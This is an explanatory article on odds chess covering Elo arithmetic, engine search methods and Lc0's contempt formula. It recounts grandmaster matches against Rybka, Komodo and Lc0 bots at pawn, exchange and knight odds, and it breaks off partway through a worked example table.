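# Grandmasters against chess engines at material and move odds

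## Odds chess and how engines choose their moves

In odds chess, one player, normally the stronger, starts with an agreed disadvantage. That player begins without a pawn or a piece, or the opponent makes extra moves at the start. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, masters gave odds to amateurs who played them for money, and players ranked amateurs by the handicap they needed. A "rook player" could compete evenly with a master who started without a rook. The custom faded from serious competition in the twentieth century but returned once no human could beat chess engines, the programs that calculate and play chess moves, on equal terms.

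An equal game between a top engine and a human now yields very little information, and the Elo rating system shows why. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts a score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The formula in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* (FIDE is the International Chess Federation) is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where $D$ is a player's rating lead and $E$ the average score per game to expect. A lead of 200 points gives $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76, and the official tables of FIDE (2023) have the same figure. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman (2024), in *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You*, describes the play of Stockfish, the engine that usually tops the rating lists, as 3500-level. Against a human rated 2800 the formula then predicts 0.98. (Engine ratings come mostly from games between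 engines, so the 3500 is only loosely comparable with a human rating.) Ten games would probably end 10–0 or 9½–½ whichever top engine was playing. A handicap brings the expected score back towards one half, where a match can separate a better engine from a worse one.

The same formula can also estimate a rating from a score. In November 2025, a bot built on Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine that pairs a neural network with a tree search, gave a rook to players with an average rating of 2166. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the bot won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 points from 31 games, or 0.71 per game. Solving for the rating lead gives $D = 400 \log_{10}(0.71/0.29)$, or about 155 points. The bot's performance rating, which is the rating that would predict its score, was therefore 2321. This rating is for Lc0 without a rook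 at that time control, and the sampling error over 31 games is about 60 points in either direction.

### The handicaps and their sizes

The engine gives the odds in all the handicaps below. It plays White unless the human also receives the first move, which players write as "and move".

Two people who work on Lc0's odds bots have each given a scale of handicap size. A developer who signs as Naphthalin published one in 2024 in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*. Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers and tunes their settings, gave the other in the Leela Chess Zero report on Jerusalem.

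| Handicap | Starting position | Kaufman 2025 | Naphthalin 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | Engine lacks its f2-pawn | 1 | – |
| Pawn and move | Engine has Black and lacks its f7-pawn | – | – |
| Extra moves | Human has White and makes two or more moves before the engine's first, often with the f7-pawn missing too | – | – |
| Exchange | Engine lacks its a1-rook, human lacks the b8-knight | – | – |
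| Knight | Engine lacks its b1- or g1-knight | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rook | Engine lacks its a1-rook | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Queen for knight | Engine lacks its queen, human lacks the b8-knight | – | – |
| Queen | Engine lacks its queen | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The missing pawn is always the f-pawn, because removing any other pawn opens a line for a rook, a bishop or the queen, which partly makes up for the loss. Pawn and move is much harsher than pawn odds, since Black has a hole next to the king and White moves first. At extra-move odds, the free moves may not cross the middle of the board, because otherwise White could sometimes win by force at once. Exchange odds hurt most late in the game, because a knight is more useful than a rook in the opening, but the rook becomes more useful as pieces leave the board.

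Both scales differ from the values beginners learn (knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), which Kaufman considers endgame values with little bearing on the initial position. The two scales give the same value for the knight, and also for the bishop if Naphthalin's 7.0 for the pair is halved to 3.5, Kaufman's figure. They differ on the rook. Kaufman argues that rook odds are closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds, whereas Naphthalin's 4.6 for the rook is slightly closer to the value of two knights, 6.0.

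Kaufman and Naphthalin disagree partly about units. Kaufman sets the f-pawn at 1 and measures everything else against it. Naphthalin leaves out pawns and extra moves, arguing that a missing pawn changes the opening structure and that extra moves may speed up the engine's own development. A point on Naphthalin's scale corresponds to roughly 70 Elo of performance, and the choice of colour to about 100. Kaufman's estimates of a fair match in classical chess (90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move) imply a much steeper rate of about 200 rating points for a single step of his scale, since he pairs knight odds with an opponent rated about 2600 and rook odds with one rated about 2400.

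A material handicap is unlikely to be worth the same number of Elo points at every level of play. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, expected score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve whether it is plotted against an engine's evaluation or against a rating difference, which justifies using material odds, but the slope of the evaluation curve changes with the players' level. Kaufman estimated in 2008 that a knight is worth around a thousand Elo points when the weaker player is near international master level, and perhaps fifty between average eight-year-olds, who often lose pieces anyway. The material and Elo scales are therefore best used to rank handicaps.

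### Alpha-beta search

Engines choose moves by looking ahead, and two families of engine do this differently. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all the strong chess programs before 2017 belonged to the older family, which relied on alpha-beta search with hand-made, chess-specific rules. Stockfish belongs to this family, as does Komodo, which Kaufman worked on for years.

An alpha-beta program builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and carries the scores back to the root, assuming each side picks whatever is best for itself. It saves computation by skipping branches that cannot change the result. Suppose White has one move that secures +0.5, and the program finds a Black reply to another move that holds White to +0.2. The program drops the second move without examining Black's other replies, because Black already has one that makes it worse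 than the first. The result is the same as a full search to that depth would give.

The rule values a move by the opponent's best reply alone, which matters a great deal in odds games. If the opponent has ten possible replies, the engine rates a position where all ten win the same as one where only one wins, provided that its search finds the winning reply.

Engines traditionally scored positions in pawns, so +1.30 meant an advantage worth slightly more than one pawn. By the end of 2020, Stockfish and Komodo had replaced their hand-written scoring with small neural networks that run on an ordinary processor, and their scores became less closely tied to material. Stockfish now normalises its evaluation so that 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, regardless of material.

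### Lc0's network and PUCT search

Lc0 follows the design of AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind beat the best alpha-beta engines of 2017. Its neural network takes in a position and returns two things. The policy is a probability for each legal move, and the value is an estimate of the result. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out how the search uses them. For each move the program stores $P$, the network's prior probability for that move; $N$, the number of visits the search has made to it; and $Q$, the average evaluation of everything examined beneath it, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It then follows the move with the highest value of

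$$\text{PUCT} = Q + c_{puct} \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{total}}}{1 + N}$$

where $N_{total}$ counts the visits to the parent position and $c_{puct}$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks with each visit.

In an invented example, a position has two legal moves and 100 visits so far, and $c_{puct}$ is 1. Move A has $P = 0.8$, 90 visits and $Q = 0.10$. Move B has $P = 0.2$, 9 visits and $Q = 0$. The remaining visit went to the position itself. The formula gives $0.10 + 8/91$, or about 0.19, for A and $0 + 2/10$, or 0.20, for B, so the search follows B even though its average is worse. It chooses moves the same way at each position below until it reaches one it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that new position, or node, at, say, −0.30 from the standpoint of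 the side choosing between A and B. The program adds the visit and the value to every position on the path. B now has 10 visits and an average of −0.03, its PUCT value falls to about 0.15, and the next visit goes to A. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

The opponent's moves inside the tree come from the same formula, with the signs reversed. At first the search spreads its visits over several plausible replies, so a move that sets problems for the opponent gets some credit for the replies that go wrong. As visits accumulate they gather on the strongest reply, and the average drifts towards the verdict that an alpha-beta search would reach. (Contempt, a setting that makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker than itself, works against this drift.)

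At normal chess the two families are close in strength. Kaufman put Stockfish ahead in 2024 and said Lc0's place depended on the hardware. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Lc0 with newer networks has since beaten Stockfish in the final of a Top Chess Engine Championship cup and won both of the championship's Swiss events. Poor results at odds therefore need an explanation other than generally weak play.

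### Win, draw and loss

AlphaZero evaluated each position with a single number that treated a draw as half a win. Since July 2019, Lc0's networks have estimated the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, an output players call WDL. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* gives a sample output of 395, 324 and 281, in thousandths. The search still needs one number, and the simplest conversion is $Q = W - L$, which gives 0.114 here.

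Lc0's win, draw and loss probabilities give more information than the difference between the win and loss probabilities alone. Lc0 and Stockfish drew two games in the same championship match. In one, Lc0's draw probability stayed below one half until move 50, although Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22. In the other, Lc0's draw probability was high from early on.

In a bad position, though, converting the estimates to $Q$ almost erases useful differences between moves. Suppose one move has estimates of 1% win, 4% draw and 95% loss, and another has 2%, 6% and 92%. The second doubles the chance of winning, yet $Q$ only rises from −0.94 to −0.90. Such a small gap has little effect on the search, so the policy's prior has more influence on which moves get visits.

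### What a network learns from self-play

The program learns both the policy and the value through self-play, starting each game from the normal starting position (AlphaZero played 44 million games). Training adjusts the network so that its policy matches the visit counts of the search and its value matches the results of the games. The network trains only on positions that the program's own moves lead to.

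A setting called temperature controls how far those moves stray. As Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, explains, the program picks each move $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. With 90 visits to A and 10 to B, a temperature of 1 plays B one time in ten, and a temperature of 0.5 about one time in eighty. Low temperatures produce strong games that resemble one another. Higher ones add variety at the price of weaker moves.

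Even high temperatures rarely produce anything like an odds position. The starting position without White's b1-knight can arise in a normal game only if White moves the knight to where it is captured and both sides then return their other pieces to their starting squares. More ordinary positions with a knight missing do arise after blunders, but because the same network plays both sides, the side with the extra knight usually wins, and the network learns to evaluate the position as lost for the other side. The training games include almost no examples of such positions in which the side with the extra knight is far weaker. *Learning to Play* gives an extreme example of this dependence on training games. AlphaZero used one design for Go, chess and shogi, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Lc0's developers later trained odds networks on games that start with a piece missing.

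### Objectively lost and likely to lose

A position is objectively lost for the engine if the opponent wins with perfect play, whatever the engine does. That is a fact about the position alone, and it has three possible values: won, drawn or lost. The score the engine can expect against a particular opponent is a different quantity,

$$V(s; h) = \Pr(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{draw})$$

for position $s$ and human $h$, and it depends on how strong that human is and how much time is on the clock. Suppose the engine has two moves, both objectively losing. After one of them almost any sensible reply wins for the human. After the other only a single reply wins, and players of this strength find it 40% of the time. Perfect-play analysis has no ground for preferring either, while in practice the choice between them may decide the game.

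Nobody has proved that the starting positions at piece odds are lost. Endgame tables give exact results for up to seven pieces, and a knight-odds game begins with 31. The claim that these positions are "objectively lost" therefore rests on engine evaluations. Kaufman takes an evaluation above 1.00 to mean that the position is more likely than not won with perfect play, and one above 2.00 to indicate high confidence in the win. He puts the dividing line at about 0.7 of a pawn, so a missing f-pawn is somewhat borderline and a missing knight is far beyond the line.

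Kaufman also warns that the evaluation doesn't measure how easy the win is. A position can show +10 and still require five brilliant moves in a row. He thinks Lc0's search partly measures the difficulty because it averages over replies. In a rook endgame with four pawns against three, a theoretical draw but awkward for the defender, Stockfish settled on 0.00 on his laptop, while Lc0 still showed +0.18 after several minutes.

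An engine's evaluation and human results can differ even in level positions. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within a tenth of a point of zero and looked at how people fared from them on the chess server Lichess. After allowing for the players' ratings, the typical position favoured one side by about two percentage points. Park then split the accounts into two separate groups and found that the advantage in one group predicted the advantage in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 0 would mean noise and 1 full agreement. The effect is small, and the positions themselves may not be the cause, because players who choose an opening may know it better than their ratings suggest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

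The time control matters enormously at large odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize that Kaufman offered to titled players who could win more games than they lost over 30 blitz games at queen for knight odds, a start he calls "resignable". At three minutes a player with no added time, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating over 2700, eventually won the prize by 20 to 14, and nobody else reached an even score. Kaufman has no doubt that the bot would do worse with every minute added to the clock.

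## Matches against engines built for normal chess, 2007 to 2020

Xiong played a bot that its developers had tuned for odds games. Between 2007 and 2020, titled players received odds from ordinary commercial engines, first Rybka and then Komodo, with a few settings changed. Both engines used alpha-beta search. Kaufman worked on both and hosted several of the matches at his home in Maryland, so much of the record comes from his own reports, in which he is candid about the defeats.

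| Date | Engine (cores) | Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Engine–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2007 | Rybka (4) | Ehlvest | One pawn, a different one each game | 45'+10" | 5.5–2.5 |
| Jul 2007 | Rybka | Ehlvest | Equal material; Ehlvest has White and more time | – | 4.5–1.5 |
| Aug 2007 | Rybka (4) | Benjamin | One pawn, a different one each game | 60'+30" | 4.5–3.5 |
| Jan 2008 | Rybka | Benjamin | Draws count as wins for Benjamin | 90'+30" | 6–2 |
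| Mar 2008 | Rybka (4) | Dzindzichashvili | One pawn, Rybka always Black | 45'+10" | 4–4 |
| Jun 2008 | Rybka | Meyer | Knight | – | 0–4 |
| Jul 2008 | Rybka | Meyer | Pawn and three moves | – | 3–1 |
| Jul 2008 | Rybka 3 (8) | Dzindzichashvili | Pawn and move | 30'+20" | 2.5–1.5 |
| Sep 2008 | Rybka 3 (8) | Milov | White only (2 games), pawn and move (2), exchange (4) | 90'+30" | 3.5–4.5 |
| Aug 2015 | Komodo 9.1 (24) | Neuman | Two pawns (5), pawn and move (1) | 45'+15" | 2–4 |
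| Sep 2015 | Komodo 9.2 (24) | Movsesian | Pawn and move (4), exchange (2) | 45'+15" | 4.5–1.5 |
| Jan 2016 | Komodo | Nakamura | Four different handicaps | 45'+15" | 2.5–1.5 |
| 2018 | Komodo | Vachier-Lagrave | Six different handicaps | – | 4.5–1.5 |
| Apr 2020 | Komodo | Smerdon | Knight | Rapid | 1–5 |

### Rybka at pawn and exchange odds

When Kaufman joined the Rybka team in 2007, he wanted the program to give a grandmaster pawn and move in a serious match and win. *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) describes how the team worked up to this over three matches. In each match, Rybka gave up each of its eight pawns in turn, not just the usual f-pawn. It beat Jaan Ehlvest by three points, beat Joel Benjamin by one point with alternating colours, and tied with Roman Dzindzichashvili while playing Black in every game.

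With equal material the grandmasters did much worse. Mark Weeks records that in the second Ehlvest match Rybka had a severely limited opening book and no endgame tables, but won three games and drew three. Against Benjamin at draw odds it won six and drew two, which Kaufman, in the forum thread *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (2022), counts as 7–1 by normal scoring. Removing one of the engine's pawns therefore let grandmasters win some games but did not yet make them favourites.

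Kaufman reached his goal in July 2008, when Rybka 3 beat Dzindzichashvili by a single point at pawn and move. In the third game, Dzindzichashvili failed to win a won position. His advantage grew to two pawns, and he headed for an endgame with his extra pawn intact. Kaufman thinks 52.h5 would have won for certain. Dzindzichashvili waited one move too long, and Rybka gave up a rook for a knight (54...Rxf6) to block the position. Short of time and unable to find a way through, he offered a draw. Kaufman then had Rybka play both sides from the final position at three seconds a move, and White won.

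Two months later Vadim Milov, rated 2705 and 28th in the world, became the first grandmaster to win a match against Rybka. *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) reports that Milov scored half a point from two games in which his only advantage was having White, 1.5 from two at pawn and move, and 2.5 from four at exchange odds. The second pawn-and-move game closed up early. Milov built an attack on the side where he had the extra pawn, while Rybka shuffled its pieces until it was too late for counterplay. Kaufman attributed the loss to Rybka often closing the position when it was behind in material, because a blocked position is more likely to end in a draw. The same habit had saved Rybka half a point against Dzindzichashvili. Kaufman had set contempt at 50 (half a pawn) to discourage it and concluded that he should have set it higher.

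At these handicaps, Rybka did roughly as well against Milov as the ratings predicted. Using tests between engines, Kaufman valued the exchange at about 450 Elo points, pawn and move at 500 and the White pieces at 50, which makes an average handicap of 363 points over the eight games. Adding that to Milov's rating and adjusting for the score gives Rybka a performance rating of about 3025, compared with Kaufman's earlier estimate of around 3100.

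### Two pawns against a 2464-rated grandmaster

Komodo's results at two-pawn odds were much harder to predict. Before its 2015 matches in Prague, Kaufman had Komodo give two pawns to Rybka 2.3.2a, an older engine, and Komodo won 27–13. He reported this in a forum thread, where Blass objected, in *13 years of computer chess* (2015), that such tests exaggerate an engine's chances against people, because older programs play far below grandmaster level once they are well ahead. Kaufman didn't accept that they become extremely weak. He thought they keep playing normal chess and will enter huge complications to gain a hundredth of a pawn, which is a bad way to win a won game. Kai Laskos, another poster, played Komodo against a copy of itself that had a hundredth of the thinking time, and the score was level after four games. He tentatively predicted that Komodo would do fairly well at two-pawn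 odds against grandmasters rated 2500 to 2600.

*Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) reports that Petr Neuman, rated 2464, drew his first two games against Komodo, which played without its c2- and f2-pawns. In the first, Komodo sacrificed a knight with 17.Nxf5 and got enough of an attack to force a draw by repeated checks. Neuman won the next three games by setting up a solid pawn structure, forcing exchanges of pieces and reaching winning endgames. He asked for a more competitive handicap in the last game, so Komodo gave only pawn and move, and Neuman resigned after 34 moves.

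Gersenson, who organised the Prague matches, also published approximate Elo values for the handicaps: 450 for pawn and move, 500 for the exchange, 400 to 700 for two pawns, 1100 for a knight and 1400 for a rook. He listed Komodo at 3300, which is 836 points above Neuman. Subtracting the two-pawn handicap leaves Komodo 136 to 436 points ahead, so it should have scored between 3.4 and 4.6 points from the five games, but it scored 1. That result implies a handicap of nearly 1100 points, about the value he gave for a knight. The sampling error over five games is well over a hundred points, but the difference from his estimate of 400 to 700 is still large.

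The table's predictions were more accurate for the smaller handicaps. Sergei Movsesian, a former top-ten player rated 2658, played Komodo the following month at pawn and move and at exchange odds. The same calculation gives Komodo about 3.6 points from six games if its rating was 3200, as Gersenson listed it for that match, or 4.4 if it was 3300. Komodo won three games and drew three, scoring 4.5. Neuman, rated almost 200 points below Movsesian, had beaten the same engine three times in a row, but Movsesian had only a pawn or the exchange to work with and no easy path to a winning endgame.

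### Nakamura, January 2016

Alexander Lenderman also lost games to Komodo at both exchange odds and pawn and move, according to *Komodo Rocks Lenderman Nakamura Match Slated for Jan*. Hikaru Nakamura, rated 2787, was a much tougher opponent. Kaufman's *Nakamura vs. Komodo* ranked him fifth in the world at classical chess and first at blitz. He and Komodo played four games on 6 and 7 January at 45'+15", each with a different handicap. Komodo presumably ran on 24 cores, its usual number according to Copeland's *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match*. Unless otherwise cited, the comments below are Kaufman's and appear with the game scores in ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016).

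In the first game Komodo played Black without its f7-pawn and initially evaluated its position as 1.5 pawns down. Nakamura traded queens by move six, which Kaufman thought was a poor choice for a player who wanted to win, since it gave up White's attacking chances. Komodo sacrificed two more pawns for an attack and gained the advantage. By move 41 it had a bishop, a knight and one pawn against a bishop and three pawns. It then played 41...Nxd3, exchanging its knight for Nakamura's last piece. After that, Komodo could not make progress without giving up its last pawn, and the game was drawn on move 54 with Komodo still showing an advantage of about 0.8 of a pawn. Kaufman thought the exchange made the draw too easy, although White would probably have held anyway. He attributed the mistake to engines' general habit of assuming "the opponent will see what they see".

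The second handicap was milder, with Komodo playing White without its f2-pawn. The evaluation began at −0.65, reached 0.00 on move 29 and mostly stayed there to the end. Komodo traded queens by capturing on f5 at move 39 and pushed a passed pawn to the seventh rank. Nakamura then drew by checking the king back and forth with his rook.

Nakamura came closest to winning in the game at exchange odds, which he thought was his best chance. After twelve moves, Komodo's evaluation had him nearly two pawns ahead. Kaufman, who expected Komodo to lose, points out that White has to make concessions at these odds to avoid an endgame. But Nakamura played 14...a5 instead of capturing a pawn en passant, and Komodo won the exchange back. Nakamura still had the better position and attacked the king. Kaufman thinks the attack would probably have beaten any human defender, but Komodo defended and the game ended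 in perpetual check.

In the last game, Nakamura started with pawns already on e4 and d4 and a knight on f3, and he also moved first. After fifteen moves he had little of this head start left, and after twenty the position looked like an ordinary King's Indian Defence, a standard opening. Komodo gradually outplayed him and won in 58 moves, taking the match 2.5 to 1.5.

One game at each of four handicaps provides very little evidence about any one of them. If six in ten games between Nakamura and Komodo at exchange odds would end in draws, a single game would most likely be drawn, whether Nakamura or Komodo would win the other four. The order of difficulty is also uncertain, since the only decisive game was the last one, played at a handicap that Kaufman considered smaller than two of the others. Across all four games, Komodo's performance rating while giving odds was about 2880, with a sampling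 error of roughly 150 points.

Preparation is another reason for caution. Nakamura received a bonus of $200 for a draw and $600 for a win, which Blass, in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, thought far too little to make a professional prepare seriously. A human starting from an unusual position loses his usual opening knowledge, while the engine can work out good moves during the game. Blass expected a better result from someone with six months to study and a large prize to play for.

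The match shows that odds of a pawn or the exchange did not give one of the world's best players an easy win at this time control. The other games support this for the exchange. Kaufman counted eleven attempts by grandmasters to beat Komodo at exchange odds, and none succeeded. If each attempt had the same chance of success, and that chance were above 24%, eleven failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

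### Free moves and missing material

Extra moves differ from extra material because their value fades. According to an old saying, a pawn is worth three moves, and Kaufman rated Nakamura's four-move start as a bigger handicap than the f2-pawn but smaller than pawn and move. To benefit, the human has to attack or gain space before the engine catches up. Trading pieces doesn't help, because the human has no extra material. In *Nakamura vs. Komodo*, Laskos was asked about the remaining games and called this handicap the trickiest for Nakamura. His rule of thumb, based on his simulations, was that extra material helps a human against a computer more than a positional advantage of the same nominal size.

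Rybka's two matches with John Meyer fit the rule. Meyer was a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. In June 2008 he won all four games at knight odds. A few weeks later he lost 3–1 at odds of the f7-pawn and three free moves. In Kaufman's later tests between engines, that handicap was about midway in size between pawn-and-two-moves odds and knight odds. Because the second handicap was smaller, the two results don't isolate the effect of free moves, but the swing between them is very large for a modest difference in size.

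In their 2018 match, Komodo beat Maxime Vachier-Lagrave at pawn and two moves, at two-pawn odds, without its queen when he lacked a rook and a knight, and without a knight when he lacked his f7-pawn. It lost when it gave the exchange and a pawn, and drew from a composed starting position. Vachier-Lagrave was far stronger than Neuman, yet he lost his game at two-pawn odds. A single game doesn't overturn the results of Neuman's five, but it suggests that how the human plays may matter as much as his rating.

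### How Smerdon won with an extra knight

David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster who had not played a serious game since 2017, gives the clearest account of how to beat an engine at knight odds. He beat Komodo 5-1 in six rapid games in April 2020. According to Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, many experts had expected him to lose heavily, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey before the match predicted a resounding win for the engine. Smerdon, in *Knight Slays Dragon*, thinks people found it hard to weigh two huge and opposite advantages against each other, so they looked at only one.

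The first game seemed to prove the experts right. Smerdon blundered the extra piece back in the opening, and Komodo then beat him easily with material level. In the second he sacrificed a pawn to exchange queens as early as he could. Later he spent nearly all his remaining time on 27...Rg8, which gave up a second pawn to exchange a pair of rooks and damage Komodo's pawn structure. In the third he gave up a good bishop with 18...Bxf3 to force the queens off. He won both of these games and concluded that he should give up almost anything to simplify, even when another move was objectively stronger.

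Each exchange removes a piece that the engine could use to create threats, while the extra knight stays on the board. Two pawns is a lot to give up, but a player who is a knight up can spare them if the remaining position is easy to play. An engine in his place would probably have declined. In the thread *Dragon vs GM Nakamura Analog Handicap Match*, Kaufman says that modern programs trade pieces when ahead, but that most would probably not give up a pawn for a queen exchange when only a knight up. A human opponent has a good reason to give up more, since he has to find the moves himself with his clock running.

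Overnight, Kaufman set Komodo to avoid the French Defence, which he and Smerdon agreed made things much easier for the human. Smerdon switched to the Stonewall Dutch for all three remaining games. In this opening Black puts pawns on d5, e6 and f5 and tries to keep the centre locked. He chose it to avoid open tactical positions and positions where Komodo had much more space or bishops were worth more than knights. The Stonewall's usual drawback is a bishop stuck behind Black's own pawns, but Smerdon pointed out that this bishop was an extra piece because White was a knight short.

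Komodo could not avoid a series of exchanges in the fourth game. In the sixth, it helped to close the position by putting pawns on d4, e3 and f4, mirroring Black's. This removed the tactics from the game, and Smerdon slowly worked towards checkmate, which he gave on move 85. Simplifying is not always enough, as the fifth game shows. Smerdon gave up a pawn on move 26 to exchange all the queens and rooks, but he misjudged how hard the resulting endgame would be. He did not find the winning plan until 84...Kd3, and gave checkmate on move 103.

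Neuman and Smerdon used much the same method five years apart, and Milov had also tried to avoid complicated tactics. Kaufman had known since 2008 that a strong player could win at knight odds just by trading pieces. By 2015 Komodo had a setting, called contempt, meant to counter this by making the engine avoid exchanges. But in tests at knight odds against a weaker engine, Komodo scored worse with contempt set to 150 than with it set to 100 or turned off. Kaufman thought the highest value made Komodo play too passively in order to avoid exchanges.

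### What a knight costs an engine

Smerdon's win was less surprising than the forecasts suggested. He put Komodo's rating lead at 900 Elo, which predicts a 99.5% score for the engine at equal material. If a knight is worth 1100 Elo, as in Gersenson's table, Komodo started 200 Elo behind and should have scored about 1.4 points from six games, and it scored 1. But Kaufman's earlier tests against unrelated engines had put the knight at only about 700 Elo, which gives Komodo an expected score of 4.6.

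The value of a knight therefore seems to depend heavily on who has the extra one. Kaufman found the same contrast between engines. When Komodo gave a knight to Komodo 8, an earlier version, it managed three draws in 404 fast games, which implies a value of well over a thousand points. He suggested that unrelated engines evaluate positions differently and so reach wild positions where the side with less material has chances, while a weaker version of the same program also evaluates every position as bad for the side giving odds. Humans also avoid chaotic positions, so he expected games between versions of the same program to predict results against people better. Smerdon's match and the three Neuman won on his way to a lead at two-pawn odds fit this expectation.

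Komodo Dragon, the successor that evaluates positions with a neural network, did somewhat better but still lost more games than it won. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), written for the Lc0 team, reports that Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. That is 7 points from 21 games, or about 120 Elo below its opponents. If they were rated around 2500, Dragon without a knight was playing at roughly 2380. The 21 games may not include Smerdon's, since Dragon had several other knight-odds opponents, including Ben Finegold (Kaufman, 2022, *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*).

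An engine that no human could beat on equal terms was thus losing at knight odds to grandmasters well below the world's best. After 2023, Lc0's odds bots did far better from the same starting positions against stronger players, although they had no comparable lead over Stockfish or Komodo at normal chess. Their results made it hard to argue that a knight is too much for any engine to give a grandmaster.

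## The view that engines expect too much of their opponents

Lc0's developers made their first gains at odds without training a new network. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, traces the project to Naphthalin's suggestion that contempt would make Lc0 play much better when giving odds, and for the first year the developers changed little else. The suggestion rests on a diagnosis Kaufman had already made after Komodo's first game with Nakamura, that a normal engine assumes its opponent will always find the best reply and so misses chances a human would have given it. If that is the main fault, changing the assumption should help a great deal even with the same network.

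### What the best-reply assumption costs

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess article about Lc0's odds bots, starts with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses each throw at random with equal probability, but that player also can't take advantage of an opponent who always throws rock. To do so, the player has to throw paper more often, which the opponent can exploit by switching to scissors. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Normal chess engines look for unexploitable moves, so some critics call them "Nash solvers".

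An invented example shows how this can hurt a side that is already losing. Suppose an engine is a knight down and has a quiet move with an expected score of 0.10 against a certain human. It could instead set a trap, with an expected score of 0.60 if the human falls for it and 0.02 if the human finds the only refutation. The trap is the better choice if the human misses the refutation more than about 14% of the time. An alpha-beta search that finds the refutation will reject the trap however often people miss it.

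In a level game, the same assumption does much less harm. The quiet move might be worth 0.60, and the trap 0.90 if it works and 0.10 if it fails, so the trap is the better choice only if the human misses the refutation more than five times in eight. An engine that is a piece down has little left to lose, so the assumption can matter a lot at odds.

The best-reply assumption also affects how engines lose. When every move allows a forced mate, an engine normally plays the one that delays mate the longest. It will allow a mate in twelve of obvious checks over a mate in eight that starts with a quiet queen move few people would consider. Earlier in the game, it chooses the line that leaves it least far behind after best play, even if that line trades queens and gives the human an easy endgame with an extra piece. Smerdon aimed for such endgames against Komodo.

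Lc0's odds bots often do the opposite. In one example from *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, the bot, playing Black, retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, although this makes its position objectively worse. The article also shows several odd pawn structures from the bots' openings and argues that humans have too little experience of them to know where the weaknesses are. Both habits would probably fail against an opponent as strong as Lc0.

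Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who writes about engines, used Lc0 with contempt to look for new ideas in normal openings. He reports in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that when he gave these positions to Stockfish or Komodo, they dropped the attack and headed for a worse but holdable endgame. He therefore recommends practising such ideas against Lc0 with contempt still on.

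A human giving odds would not have to expect as much of the opponent as an engine does. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur reports needing about fifty games to beat Stockfish with a material advantage, and suggests that a grandmaster in Stockfish's place might have done better by choosing traps with the opponent's psychology in mind. This is a guess, but it fits the way masters once gave odds to amateurs.

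### How Lc0's contempt works

The contempt settings in Rybka and Komodo adjusted evaluations in pawns. Lc0 estimates win, draw and loss probabilities, and in July 2023 its developers released a version of contempt that changes those probabilities directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* lists piece odds among the uses of this version, along with more aggressive play against weaker opponents and openings that avoid draws.

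For each new position in the search, Lc0 converts the network's loss and win probabilities, $L$ and $W$, into

$$a = \ln\left(\frac{1}{L} - 1\right), \qquad b = \ln\left(\frac{1}{W} - 1\right)$$

so $a$ is large when a loss is unlikely, and $b$ is large when a win is unlikely. From these it calculates a sharpness $s$ and an advantage $m$:

$$s = \frac{2}{a+b}, \qquad m = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

An $m$ of +1 means a 50% chance of winning, and −1 means a 50% chance of losing. Sharpness is high when a win and a loss are both fairly likely compared with a draw. Contempt then raises the advantage in proportion to the square of the sharpness,

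$$m' = m + c\,s^2$$

where $c$ depends on how much weaker the opponent is supposed to be. Finally, Lc0 converts back to probabilities:

$$W' = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-m')/s}}, \qquad L' = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+m')/s}}, \qquad D' = 1 - W' - L'$$

With $c = 0$ these formulas return the original probabilities. The model is old. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, noticed that the squared sharpness is another form of the draw parameter that engine testers had used for years. Another poster in the thread, BeyondCritics, traced the model to the rating program BayesElo and showed that the much simpler expression $WL/D$ gives the same ranking of positions by sharpness.

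In the constructed example below, a losing engine has to choose between a quiet move and a sharp one, and $c$ is 2.

| | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| Network's W / D / L | 1 / 29 / 70% | 3 / 17 / 80% |
| Expected score | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Sharpness $s$ | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Advantage $m$ | −1.45 | −2.33 |
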